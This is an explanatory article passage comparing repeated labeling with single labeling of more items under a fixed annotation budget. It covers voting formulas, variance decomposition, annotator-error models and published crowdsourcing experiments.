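# Repeated labeling versus labeling more items under a fixed budget

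## What a label budget buys: more items or more labels per item

In data annotation, people label examples that are used to train or test machine learning models, such as images, texts, or pairs of chatbot answers. Many projects recruit non-specialists through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These annotators make mistakes, and they sometimes disagree for legitimate reasons. A project with a fixed budget can ask several people to label each example, which cancels some of the mistakes, or ask one person per example and label more examples.

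In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) set a budget of 12,000 labels for each of four language tasks: spotting offensive statements, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, and finding the words in a news article that answer a question. One training set held 12,000 items with a single label each. Another held 4,000 items with three labels each, with the majority label used for training.

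### The budget equation

An item is one thing to be judged, and a label is one annotator's judgment of one item. N is the number of labeled items, and K is the number of labels per item. Single labeling means labeling as many items as the budget allows, once each (K = 1). Repeated labeling means collecting more than one label per item (K > 1), each from a different annotator. When an item has a true answer, the annotator accuracy p is the probability that one label matches it, and the error rate is e = 1 − p.

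Money goes on two things, the items and the labels:

total cost = N × (item cost + K × label cost)

Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, reduce the two prices to one ratio, the cost of obtaining an unlabeled item divided by the cost of a label. If c is that ratio and a label costs 1, then N items with K labels each cost N × (c + K).

When items are free, c is zero and the total cost depends only on N × K, so the budget in the example covers 12,000 items with one label each or 4,000 with three. If an item costs as much as three labels, the same budget covers 3,000 items with one label each or 2,000 with three. Moving from one label to three then reduces the number of items by only one-third, compared with two-thirds when items are free, so the best K can rise as items become more expensive.

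Unlabeled items are often almost free, as when a project has already collected the text, but some cost money to prepare. Ipeirotis and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes whether two web pages describe the same product. Someone has to extract the product details from both pages before an annotator can compare them, and that work may cost more than the comparison.

### What a majority vote corrects

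A majority vote replaces the labels on an item with the answer most annotators gave. Take a question with two possible answers, an odd K so that ties cannot occur, and annotators who err independently of one another with the same accuracy p. The vote is right whenever fewer than half of the K labels are wrong. Its accuracy q is therefore

q = the sum, for i from 0 to (K − 1)/2, of C(K, i) × p^(K − i) × e^i

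where i is the number of wrong labels and C(K, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the K annotators erred. For three labels this comes to p³ + 3p²e: either all three annotators are right or exactly one is wrong. At p = 0.7 the two terms are 0.343 and 0.441, and the vote is right with probability 0.784. The same sum gives the other values below.

| Accuracy of one label (p) | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 |
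|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

Each extra pair of labels costs the same but raises accuracy by less than the pair before. At p = 0.7, the first pair adds 8.4 percentage points, the second 5.3 and the third 3.7. The gain also depends on p. It is zero when annotators guess at random or never err, and for three labels it peaks at p of about 0.79, where voting adds nearly ten points.

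Each additional label also helps less when the labels come from real annotators. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports how much each extra label on an item improved a model's predictions in three emotion-labeled dialogue datasets. In the dataset with the largest effect, the first extra label cut the prediction loss by 0.583 nats (the unit of log loss) and the second by 0.221. In the dataset with the smallest effect, the reductions were 0.180 and 0.069.

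In the running example of 12,000 labels, if p = 0.7, single labeling would give 12,000 items with about 3,600 wrong answers. Using three labels per item and a majority vote would give 4,000 items with about 864 wrong answers. Voting reduces the share of wrong answers from 30% to 21.6%, but it also reduces the number of right answers from 8,400 to 3,136. Which change matters more for training depends on how well the learning method tolerates label errors.

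When p is below 0.5, majority voting makes the labels less accurate, as the top row of the table shows. Each label is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result for juries in 1785. Few projects would keep annotators whose overall accuracy is below one half, but accuracy can fall that low on particular items, such as a sarcastic remark that most readers take literally. The formula doesn't account for such items because it assumes the same p for the whole dataset, a simplification that Ipeirotis and colleagues make explicitly.

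They do relax the assumption that all annotators are equally good. With three annotators whose accuracies are p − d, p and p + d, the majority vote is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³ − d² + 2pd². For accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, this gives 0.788, slightly worse than the best annotator alone. For closer accuracies of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the vote reaches 0.785, better than any of the three alone. A project that can identify a clearly superior annotator may therefore do better to give that person more items than to combine their labels with those of two weaker annotators.

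### Averages over many items

Sometimes the goal is to estimate a mean over a whole population of items, rather than to find the right answer for each one. A website may want to know what share of its comments readers find toxic, and a developer may want a chatbot's average rating. The labeled items are only a sample from that population.

Two kinds of variation make such a mean uncertain. Items differ from one another, so another sample of comments would have given another average. And labels on the same item differ, so other annotators would have given another average on the same comments. If "between" stands for the variance of the items' expected labels, and "within" for the average variance of labels on one item, then

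variance of the mean = (between + within / K) / N

This follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the result for language model benchmarks, where the items are questions and a model's repeated answers take the place of repeated labels. The algebra also holds for annotators if the labels on an item are independent draws. More items shrink both terms, while more labels per item shrink only the within-item term.

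Miller works through a case in which scores are 0 or 1 and the expected score of a question is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then "between" is 1/12 and "within" is 1/6. With N fixed, raising K from 1 to 2 cuts the variance by a third, raising it to 4 cuts the variance by half, and no value of K can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Under a fixed budget N does not stay the same. With free items and B labels in total, N equals B / K, and the variance becomes

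(K × between + within) / B

Now K multiplies the first term and has no effect on the second, so the variance is smallest at K = 1. For Miller's values and 12,000 labels, the standard error of the mean is 0.46 percentage points with one label per item and 0.59 with three. With three labels per item, a project would need 20,000 labels to match the precision of 12,000 labels with one per item. The two designs are equally precise only if all items have the same expected label, which almost never happens.

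Two empirical results favor labeling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that having annotators rate n documents once each gave consistently more stable results than having them rate half as many documents twice each. The budget simulation in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* favored spreading labels over more items in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14, although its stated aim was broad coverage, which suits spreading.

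*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same split and recommends averaging several answers per question, because when two models are compared on the same questions, the variation between repeated answers usually exceeds the variation between questions. This doesn't contradict the case for labeling more items, because the number of questions in a benchmark is already fixed and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it. When an annotation project pays for all its labels from one budget, repeated labels leave less money for new items.

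The result at K = 1 also depends on the assumption that new annotators label the new items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI testing, covers the design in which the same raters score every item. In that design, the error in comparing models has three parts: one shrinks with the number of items, one with the number of raters, and one with the product of the two. If some raters consistently favor one model's style, only adding raters will reduce the resulting error, no matter how many items are added. The raters need not all judge the same items, so a project can use many raters and still collect one label per item.

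If unlabeled items are free and the goal is to estimate a mean, there must be another reason to label items repeatedly. For example, the project may need a reliable answer for each item or a measure of how much annotators differ.

### Why annotators disagree

The "within" term in the variance formula combines three sources of disagreement that a project would treat differently. Suppose annotators must mark comments as toxic or acceptable, and one comment reads "Nice work, genius." A tired annotator may recognize an insult but press the wrong key, a slip that the same person would probably not repeat an hour later. Another annotator may count all sarcasm as toxic and answer the same way every time, which creates a lasting difference from a more lenient colleague. The comment may also be an ambiguous item, on which careful annotators disagree for reasons other than error, because nothing on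 the screen shows whether it is a joke between friends or a jab at a stranger.

Published taxonomies classify the causes of annotator disagreement differently. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) contrasts random disagreement, from inattention or fatigue, with systematic disagreement, from stable biases or unclear instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into data, task and annotator factors and notes that they interact, since people from different groups may resolve the same ambiguous sentence differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which is based on interviews and earlier literature, uses "ambiguity" more narrowly to mean that the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the answer. Its remedy for ambiguity is to rewrite the instructions, and its remedy for error is to retrain or filter annotators, neither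 of which requires extra labels per item.

The effect of additional labels depends on why annotators disagree. Slips are nearly independent, as the voting formula assumes, so a vote removes many of them. When annotators have lasting differences in judgment, more labels bring the result closer to the pool's average opinion, so what the result means depends on who is in the pool. When an ambiguous item divides readers 60 to 40, a larger panel makes the majority side more likely to win the vote, but it does not make that side any more correct.

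*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in its case study that stable tendencies of individual annotators and consistent patterns of agreement between them played a large part in disagreement, and that slips did not account for most of it. This is one study of one task, and the mix of causes surely varies.

The agreement rate, the usual summary statistic, is how often two annotators give the same label to the same item. It cannot show how much of their disagreement comes from slips and how much from differences in judgment. If both have accuracy p on a two-way question and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.82 at p = 0.9. But the rate is also 0.58 if nobody slips and every item divides careful readers 70 to 30. To tell these cases apart, a project needs more information, such as a second label from the same annotator on the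 same item some time later, when the annotator would tend to repeat a considered judgment but not a slip. A project that labels each item only once has no agreement rate unless it sets some items aside for repetition.

### Soft labels, preference pairs and the two uses of labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer, while a majority vote records only the most common answer. Votes of 3–0 and 2–1 yield the same majority answer but different soft labels. Ipeirotis and colleagues pass this information to a learning algorithm by making a weighted copy of the item for each distinct answer. Soft labels from few annotators are coarse. With three labels on a yes-or-no question, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is 0.28 with three labels and still 0.15 with ten.

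Much of chatbot developers' annotation effort goes into preference pairs, in which an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on these pairs until it tends to score the preferred answer higher, then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Many pairs have no true answer, so p has no clear meaning for them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

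A training label influences a model only in combination with thousands of others, and errors in some may offset errors in others. Test labels are used to measure models, usually to see whether one scores higher than another. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, point out that the habit of collecting three to five labels per test item comes from general machine learning research, not from research on evaluation. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe the choice for test sets as one between breadth and depth. They compare it to having a thousand diners each try one meal at a restaurant or having twenty diners all try the same fifty meals. Both designs produce a thousand ratings, but the first gives a better picture of the restaurant, while the second shows which dishes people disagree about.

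### Four positions

Advocates of repeated labeling favor collecting several labels for each item and combining them, so that fewer errors reach the model. Advocates of single labeling favor spending the whole budget on new items and relying on the learning method to average out the errors. In adaptive relabeling, the labels collected so far determine whether the next one goes to an old item or a new one. Researchers who study subjective judgments often want to collect many labels per item and keep them all, because they consider disagreement part of the data.

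## The case for labeling each item several times

The argument for repeated labeling starts with the cost of a label relative to the cost of an unlabeled item. Before online crowdsourcing, a label often came from an expert and cost far more than the item. Research on active learning, in which a model helps choose which items to label next, usually assumed that unlabeled items cost almost nothing. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) argued that marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk had made labels cheaper than items for some projects. For example, photographing storefronts could cost much more than paying strangers online to say what the photographs show.

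The cheap labels were also less reliable, because non-experts may lack knowledge or interest. Developers therefore faced more errors than before but could correct them more cheaply.

The same three researchers and Jing Wang extended the work in a 2010 report, which became a journal article in 2014. They claim that repeated labeling can improve both the labels and the resulting model, but does not always do so. When labels are noisy, it can be worthwhile even if items are free, and its advantage grows as items become more expensive.

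### Moving along a learning curve or up to a better one

A learning curve shows how well a model performs as the number of training items grows. It usually rises steeply, then flattens. Ipeirotis and colleagues drew a curve for each level of label accuracy, and the curves for more accurate labels were higher. When labels were right only half the time, the curve stayed flat, because such labels carry no information about a question with two possible answers.

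Buying a new item moves the model to the right along its current curve, while buying more labels for old items moves it to a higher curve. At p = 0.7, for example, a three-label majority vote moves the model from the 0.7 curve to roughly the 0.8 curve. The better purchase depends on how steep the current curve is and how far above it the next curve lies.

Extra labels for existing items can be worth buying even when new items are free, because once the learning curve has flattened, another item with an unreliable label adds little, while cleaner labels may still improve the model considerably.

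### The simulated annotators

Ipeirotis and colleagues tested the argument on eight public data sets, each with two possible labels and between 958 and 8,124 items. One task was to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, and another was to recognize spam. In each run, they held out 30% of the items as a test set with correct labels and hid the labels of the rest. Each time they used a strategy to buy a label, the program supplied the correct answer with probability p and the wrong one otherwise.

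The researchers then trained a decision tree on the purchased labels using J48, an implementation of the widely used C4.5 algorithm. A decision tree sorts items into groups through a series of questions about their attributes, such as a mushroom's odor, and predicts an item's label from the labels of the training items in the same group. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times with a new random division of the data and averaged the results.

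They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is rare. In the thyroid data, for example, a model that labeled every case negative would be right 92% of the time.

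The 2008 experiments used accuracy as the measure, with twelve data sets and ten repetitions. The later version included only data sets on which a tree trained with the original labels reached an AUC above 0.7, so that the strategies had room to differ. Many of the qualitative conclusions stayed the same, so they don't depend on the choice of measure, though the later results apply only to problems that a decision tree can learn reasonably well.

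The researchers compared three strategies. Single labeling spends each new label on a new item. Fixed round-robin labeling chooses a set of items at the start and always gives the next label to the item with the fewest labels. Generalized round-robin labeling also adds new items, but gives each one K labels before moving on to the next. Most annotation projects choose between single labeling and generalized round-robin labeling. Fixed round-robin labeling isolates the value of extra labels because the number of items never changes.

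### Relabeling a fixed set of mushrooms

In the first comparison on the mushroom data, items were free and annotators were right 60% of the time. Both strategies started with 100 items labeled once. One used all additional labels on new items, while the other used them to relabel the original 100. Relabeling produced better decision trees for the same number of labels.

After 1,100 labels, single labeling had 1,100 items, about 440 of them labeled wrong. Relabeling had 100 items with 11 labels each, and by the voting formula, a majority vote would get about 25 of them wrong. After 5,100 labels, single labeling had roughly 2,040 wrong labels among 5,100 items, compared with about 7 among the 100 relabeled items. The tree benefited from the cleaner labels even with only 100 items to learn from.

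The second comparison started with 50 items and annotators who were right 80% of the time, and this time single labeling won. A majority vote of 11 such annotators is right 98.8% of the time, so the first 550 labels would remove nearly all errors from the 50 items. The thousands of labels that followed could correct very little. Even with perfect labels, 50 items weren't enough to train a highly accurate tree, and the fixed strategy couldn't add more.

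The two comparisons differ in both annotator accuracy and the number of starting items, so they cannot show how much each contributed. They illustrate the general pattern that Ipeirotis and colleagues found on the other data sets. When labels are noisy, relabeling a fixed set can work better than labeling new items once there are enough items that the learning curve has flattened. It tends to work worse while the curve is steep or when the labels are already good.

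### K labels for every new item

Few projects would stop buying items, so the comparison with generalized round-robin labeling is more realistic. Ipeirotis and colleagues made this comparison on the mushroom data at p = 0.6, with three combinations of cost ratio and K. The table gives these settings and what follows from them, with costs expressed as multiples of the cost of one label. The vote accuracies come from the voting formula, with ties broken by a coin toss.

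| Cost ratio c | K | Cost of an item labeled once | Cost of an item labeled K times | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 22 | 0.753 |

Repeated labeling gave better results than single labeling in all three settings. The result is most surprising for free items, because the same number of labels could cover ten times as many items if each were labeled once instead of ten times. With 5,000 labels, a project could have 5,000 items with 2,000 wrong answers or 500 items with about 133 wrong answers, and the decision tree did better with the 500.

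Repeated labeling sacrifices fewer items when the items themselves cost money. In both settings with a positive c, an item with K labels costs exactly twice as much as an item with one, so the same money buys only two singly labeled items for each repeatedly labeled one. At c = 3, going from one label to five costs four more units and raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 68.3%. At c = 10, going from one label to twelve costs eleven more units and raises it from 60% to 75.3%.

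The advantage also held on data sets other than mushrooms. At c = 3 and K = 5, again with p = 0.6, majority voting beat single labeling on seven of the eight data sets and tied on the eighth, which contains artificial waveforms. The gap tended to widen as spending grew, which is consistent with a flattening learning curve. In the 2008 experiments, Sheng and colleagues varied c from 1 to 5, averaged the gain over all twelve data sets, and found that the advantage did not depend on setting c to 3.

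The case for repeated labeling is weaker when annotators are more accurate, but it doesn't disappear. At p = 0.8, repeated labeling still became more attractive relative to single labeling as c increased, so a second label can be justified for an expensive item even when the first is usually right.

These experiments tested only one value of K in each setting of the main cost comparison, so they show that repetition can beat single labeling but not how many labels per item are best. At c = 0, for example, three labels per item might have done better or worse than ten.

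### When soft labels beat a majority vote

Ipeirotis and colleagues also compared training the tree on the majority answer with training it on soft labels, which preserve the division of votes. At p = 0.6, with c = 3 and K = 5, soft labels gave better results on all eight data sets, though on some the difference was small. At p = 0.8, the advantage disappeared.

One possible explanation is that close votes are common. With five annotators who are each right 60% of the time, 57.6% of items get a 3–2 vote, and the majority is right on only 60% of those. Another 8.8% get a unanimous vote, which is right 88% of the time. Majority voting gives both kinds of item the same weight in training, whereas soft labels let the tree rely more on the items with clear votes.

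At p = 0.8, only 25.6% of items end in a 3–2 vote. The rest end 4–1 or 5–0, and their majority answers are right more than 98% of the time. The vote split therefore adds little to the majority answer, which is consistent with the paper's interpretation that the extra information was superfluous.

This benefit concerns uncertainty about which answer is true. Every item in the simulation had a true answer, and all disagreement came from error. Ipeirotis and colleagues mention items whose proper label is itself uncertain, such as a racy celebrity gossip site that could count as "adult-only" or as suitable with parental guidance, but they left them for later work.

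### How many non-experts match one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether combined non-expert labels can be good enough. They used Mechanical Turk to collect ten labels per item for five language tasks that experts had already labeled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated for six emotions and how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers first measured how closely one expert's ratings correlated with those of the other experts. They then averaged the ratings of groups of one to ten workers and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated with the experts' ratings at least as well as a single expert's did.

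On average, four workers were enough to produce a rating of expert quality. The researchers had paid $2 for 7,000 ratings, so they calculated that a dollar bought at least 875 ratings of that quality. The number of workers needed varied widely, however, as the middle columns of this table show.

| Rating | Correlation of one expert with the others | Workers needed to match an expert | Workers needed to train a better model than an expert |
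|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 2 | 1 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 2 | 1 |
| Fear | 0.711 | more than 10 | 1 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 7 | more than 10 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 2 | 1 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 9 | 1 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 5 | 2 |

Majority votes also worked well on the tasks with fixed answers. Ten workers reached 89.7% accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. They reached 94% in deciding which of two events happened first. In 177 passages containing the word "president," workers had to choose between the head of a company, the head of a foreign country and the head of the United States. Their vote went against the expert label in only one passage, by nine to one, and the expert label there was wrong.

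The last column of the table complicates the case for repetition. Snow and colleagues trained a simple model to predict a headline's emotions from its words, using the same 100 headlines with different sets of labels. On five of the seven ratings, one worker label per headline produced a better model than one expert's labels. The researchers suggested that an expert's bias affects all of that expert's labels, whereas a single set of worker labels comes from several people whose biases partly cancel. If so, a project can get much of the benefit of multiple annotators while labeling each item only once.

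More labels still improved the model's predictions. Averaged over the six emotions, the predictions correlated with the expert ratings at 0.116 when the model was trained on one expert's labels and at 0.185 when it was trained on labels from ten workers. But the set with ten labels per headline contained ten times as many labels as the set with one. Snow and colleagues did not test training on 1,000 headlines labeled once each, so their results support using non-experts more strongly than they support repeated labeling under a fixed budget.

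### Why three to five became the usual number

Sheng and colleagues wrote in 2008 that, as far as they knew, projects with unreliable annotators typically collected the same fixed number of labels for every item. They used five labels per item in their own cost experiments and started with three in their experiments on selective relabeling. Collecting several crowd labels per item and keeping the majority answer became a common way to build training sets.

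Diminishing returns from voting also favor a small number of labels per item, and avoiding ties favors an odd number. Adding a fourth label to a three-label vote does not improve it if a coin toss settles ties. Snow and colleagues point out that the same is true of adding any even-numbered annotator. A project that uses simple majority votes therefore has reason to choose three or five labels per item.

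This evidence doesn't show that three to five labels per item is optimal, and the custom looks more like a workable convention than the result of a budget calculation. On average, four non-experts could replace one expert on a given item, but the number ranged from two to more than ten within a single task. That average also doesn't account for the new items the same money could buy. Sheng and colleagues did account for that cost, but they fixed K in advance.

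### What repeated labels reveal about annotators

When several people label the same items, their answers also provide evidence about who is reliable. Simple majority voting doesn't use this evidence. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without expert answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates the error rates from that guess, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

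Snow and colleagues used a version with a small number of expert labels. They estimated how often each worker gave the right answer and weighted the worker's vote accordingly. In its simplest form, the weight is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A worker with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and a worker with p = 0.6 gets 0.41, so one worker of the first kind outweighs five of the second. A worker who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight. The full version raised accuracy over simple voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points on sentence inference and 3.4 on ordering events.

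This answers part of the objection that voting lets weak annotators overrule a strong one, but it doesn't require several labels on every item. A project could estimate each annotator's accuracy from a shared subset, or from items with known answers, and label everything else once.

### Limits of the evidence

The main experiments used randomly generated errors that were independent and equally likely for every item. Ipeirotis and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in accuracy and make correlated errors, and that a project may have too few annotators to reach high confidence on every item. The Mechanical Turk results partly address these concerns by showing that combining labels from real people can produce accurate answers. They do not show that the gain is as large as it would be with independent errors, or that it is worth more than labeling new items.

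Repeated labeling can lower overall accuracy when items differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time on average, but half the items are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are misleading, with p = 0.3. A majority vote of five raises accuracy on the easy items to 99.1% and lowers it on the misleading ones to 16.3%. Overall accuracy falls from 60% to 57.7%, whereas the formula for a uniform p = 0.6 predicts an increase to 68.3%. Sheng and colleagues recognized that some items are harder and suggested giving them more labels, but extra votes don't help on items that most annotators get wrong.

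The choice of p = 0.6 also favors repetition. The paper's evidence that so much noise can occur in practice is a case in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. On a two-way question, two people with equal accuracy and independent errors who agree 65% of the time are each right about 77% of the time. At p = 0.6 they would agree only 52% of the time, barely above chance. Such poor annotators may exist, but a project whose annotators agree this rarely might do better to rewrite the instructions or recruit other people. The advantage at p = 0.8 with costly items is therefore more relevant to many projects than the larger advantage at p = 0.6.

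In the mushroom comparison with free items and K = 10, single labeling ran out of items. The researchers set aside 30% of the 8,124 mushrooms for testing, so single labeling had to stop at about 5,700 labels, while repeated labeling continued to 20,000. The comparison therefore shows what the two strategies achieve for the same money only up to that point. Advocates of repeated labeling can reply that real collections are finite too, and that a project with money left after labeling everything once can only buy second labels. The settings with c = 3 and c = 10 do not have this problem, since single labeling needed only about 4,000 items to spend the largest budgets shown.

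Finally, every comparison of training results in the simulations used the same kind of decision tree on fairly small data sets. A majority vote corrects labels before training, so its effect on label accuracy doesn't depend on the learner. But the harm done by the remaining errors and the value of an additional item both do. A learning method that averages over errors more effectively than a decision tree could reverse the result at the same p, c and K.

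## The case for one label each on more items

Training fits a model to patterns that many items share, so it combines the labels of those items whether or not anyone has combined them beforehand. Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, describe training as a majority vote over similar items, which for many tasks would make a separate vote on each item unnecessary. A label on a new item can therefore help correct errors on similar items while also giving the model a case it hasn't seen, whereas a second label on an old item can only correct errors.

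Suppose a model makes the same prediction for a group of similar comments, and all of them have the same true answer. With 15 labels and p = 0.7, a project can label 15 comments once each or five comments three times each. If the model follows the majority of all 15 labels, it is right about the group with probability 0.950 in both designs, but labeling 15 comments gives it three times as many comments to learn from. If the project instead trains the model on the majority vote for each of the five comments, the probability drops to 0.929, because a 2–1 vote then counts as much as a 3–0 vote.

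The example works only if the comments have the same correct label. If the group mixes sincere praise with sarcasm, labels on the more common kind outvote correct labels on the rarer kind. Advocates of single labeling reply that more varied items help the model learn to distinguish sarcasm from sincere praise.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Pooling works better when unreliable annotators get less weight. The classical way to identify them comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it for patient records.

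Their model uses a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table with the probability of each response for each true answer. One annotator might mark 90% of toxic comments as toxic but also 30% of acceptable ones, and a single accuracy p would not show these rates separately. The model assumes that the probabilities depend only on the annotator and the true answer, so it treats an annotator as equally likely to misjudge an obvious insult and a subtle one.

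The method usually takes a majority vote as its first estimate of the true answers. With one label per item, the majority vote is that label. Every annotator then agrees with the estimated truth on every item, so the method estimates everyone's error rate as zero and leaves the labels unchanged.

### Rating annotators from single labels

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, get around this problem by comparing annotators with a trained model instead of with one another. Their algorithm, Model Bootstrapped EM, has five steps:

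1. Train a model on the raw labels. If an item has several labels, each answer counts in proportion to its share of them.
2. Use the model to predict an answer for every training item, and treat the predictions as provisional truth.
3. For each annotator, count how often each response occurred among the items with each predicted answer. These counts give an estimated confusion matrix.
4. For each item, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every possible true answer, given the labels and the confusion matrices of the people who gave them.
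5. Train the model again, using these probabilities as weights.

The last step changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. For each item it becomes

weighted loss = the sum, over possible answers k, of P(true answer is k) × loss if the true answer is k

Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time marks a comment as toxic, and toxic and acceptable comments are equally common. "Toxic" gets a weight of 0.9 and "acceptable" a weight of 0.1. If the annotator guesses at random, both answers get 0.5. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published an earlier correction in 2013 that used weights that grow without limit as accuracy approaches 50%. At 55% accuracy, the given answer would get a weight of 5.5.

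The algorithm uses the model's predictions to rate annotators, not to overrule individual labels. A reliable annotator's label on an unusual comment keeps its high weight even if the first model predicted a different label.

Khetan and colleagues explain why this works by considering two extreme types of annotator, those who are always right and those who choose at random. Suppose 100 annotators sort 50,000 images into ten classes, with one label per image, and 20 annotators are always right. The other 80 guess, and one guess in ten is right by luck, so 28% of all labels are correct. But the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Among pictures of cats, 28% of the labels are "cat" and about 8% are "dog," which gives the model a clear pattern to learn.

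Each annotator has labeled 500 images. If the first model gets half of the images right, an annotator who is always right will agree with it about 250 times and a guesser about 50 times, give or take seven, so the two types are easy to tell apart. In the second round, the 10,000 labels from reliable annotators get almost full weight and the other 40,000 get almost none.

The algorithm needs a first model, however, that fits correctly labeled items well and wrongly labeled ones badly. If the model memorized all its training labels, it would agree with every annotator, and the algorithm would fail in the same way as the Dawid-Skene method.

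### The error bound

Khetan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best model of its type. The result covers questions with two equally common answers. If B is the total number of labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess error ≤ C × √K / (1 − 2β) × (√(V / B) + √(log(1/δ) / B))

C is a constant, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. β is the average weight that the second round of training puts on the wrong answer.

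Under a fixed budget, only the factor √K / (1 − 2β) depends on the number of labels per item. Using more labels per item raises √K, because the budget covers fewer items, and lowers β, because each answer is less uncertain. When all annotators have the same accuracy p and the algorithm has estimated it well, β is 2p(1 − p) at K = 1, and the factor becomes 1 / (2p − 1)². The table gives the factor for three values of K, calculated from the paper's definition of β. Lower values are better.

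| Accuracy of one label (p) | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Single labeling gives the lowest bound when labeling accuracy (p) is 0.9, but repeated labeling does when p is 0.7. Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per item (K = 1) is best when p is at least 0.825. Single labeling was also best at much lower accuracies in their experiments, so the threshold may come from the bound rather than the problem itself.

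The theorem also requires a very large number of labels. One of its conditions is that B be at least 4,096 × m × log(64m / δ) for m annotators, or about 4.8 million labels for 100 annotators and δ = 0.05. The paper's test with 100 annotators used 50,000 labels at K = 1. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, but the evidence for single labeling in projects of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

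### Three tests with a fixed number of labels

The first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 annotators. Each had a 20% chance of being an annotator who was always right, and the rest guessed every label. They trained a 20-layer neural network and averaged five runs. With one label per image, their algorithm performed nearly as well as a version that was given every annotator's true confusion matrix.

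They then held the total number of labels fixed and raised K, so that two labels per image left half as many images. Their algorithm had its lowest error at K = 1, which was also the lowest error of any deployable method they tested. But results for the standard Dawid-Skene method, with its probabilities used as training weights, improved as K rose from 1 to 5, because it needs repeated labels to identify annotators who are guessing. For a project that uses the standard method and has many careless annotators, some repetition is therefore worthwhile even though it leaves fewer items labeled.

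The second, much larger test used ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 1,000 simulated annotators and a budget of 1.2 million labels. K, the number of labels per image, ranged from 1 to 9, so the number of training images fell from 1.2 million to about 133,000. The algorithm again had its lowest error with one label per image.

For the third test, Khetan and colleagues used real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared. About nine workers had labeled each image. The researchers first trained a model on all the labels for 35,000 images and measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's detections that are right with the share of the actual objects it finds. The model scored 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with the Dawid-Skene method and 0.451 with their algorithm. It scored 0.512 when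 trained on the final, corrected annotations, so even about nine labels per image left errors that noticeably harmed the model.

They then limited the budget to 35,000 labels and varied K from 1 to 7. At K = 7, only 5,000 images remained. Single labeling was again best, this time with people's actual mistakes, which need not be independent or follow a convenient pattern. This makes MS-COCO the most persuasive of the three tests, although 35,000 labels is a small budget for learning 80 kinds of object, which makes additional images especially valuable.

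### Single labeling without rating annotators

The advantage of single labeling doesn't depend entirely on Khetan and colleagues' algorithm. Shimizu and Wakabayashi trained ordinary models on simulated labels, with average annotator accuracies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits, classifying photographs into 10 or 100 classes, and finding names or medical terms in text. For each task they tried three budgets, the largest equal to the number of available training items and the smallest a tenth of that. They labeled each item 1, 5, 20 or 50 times, and combined repeated labels by simple voting or by votes weighted with the Dawid-Skene method.

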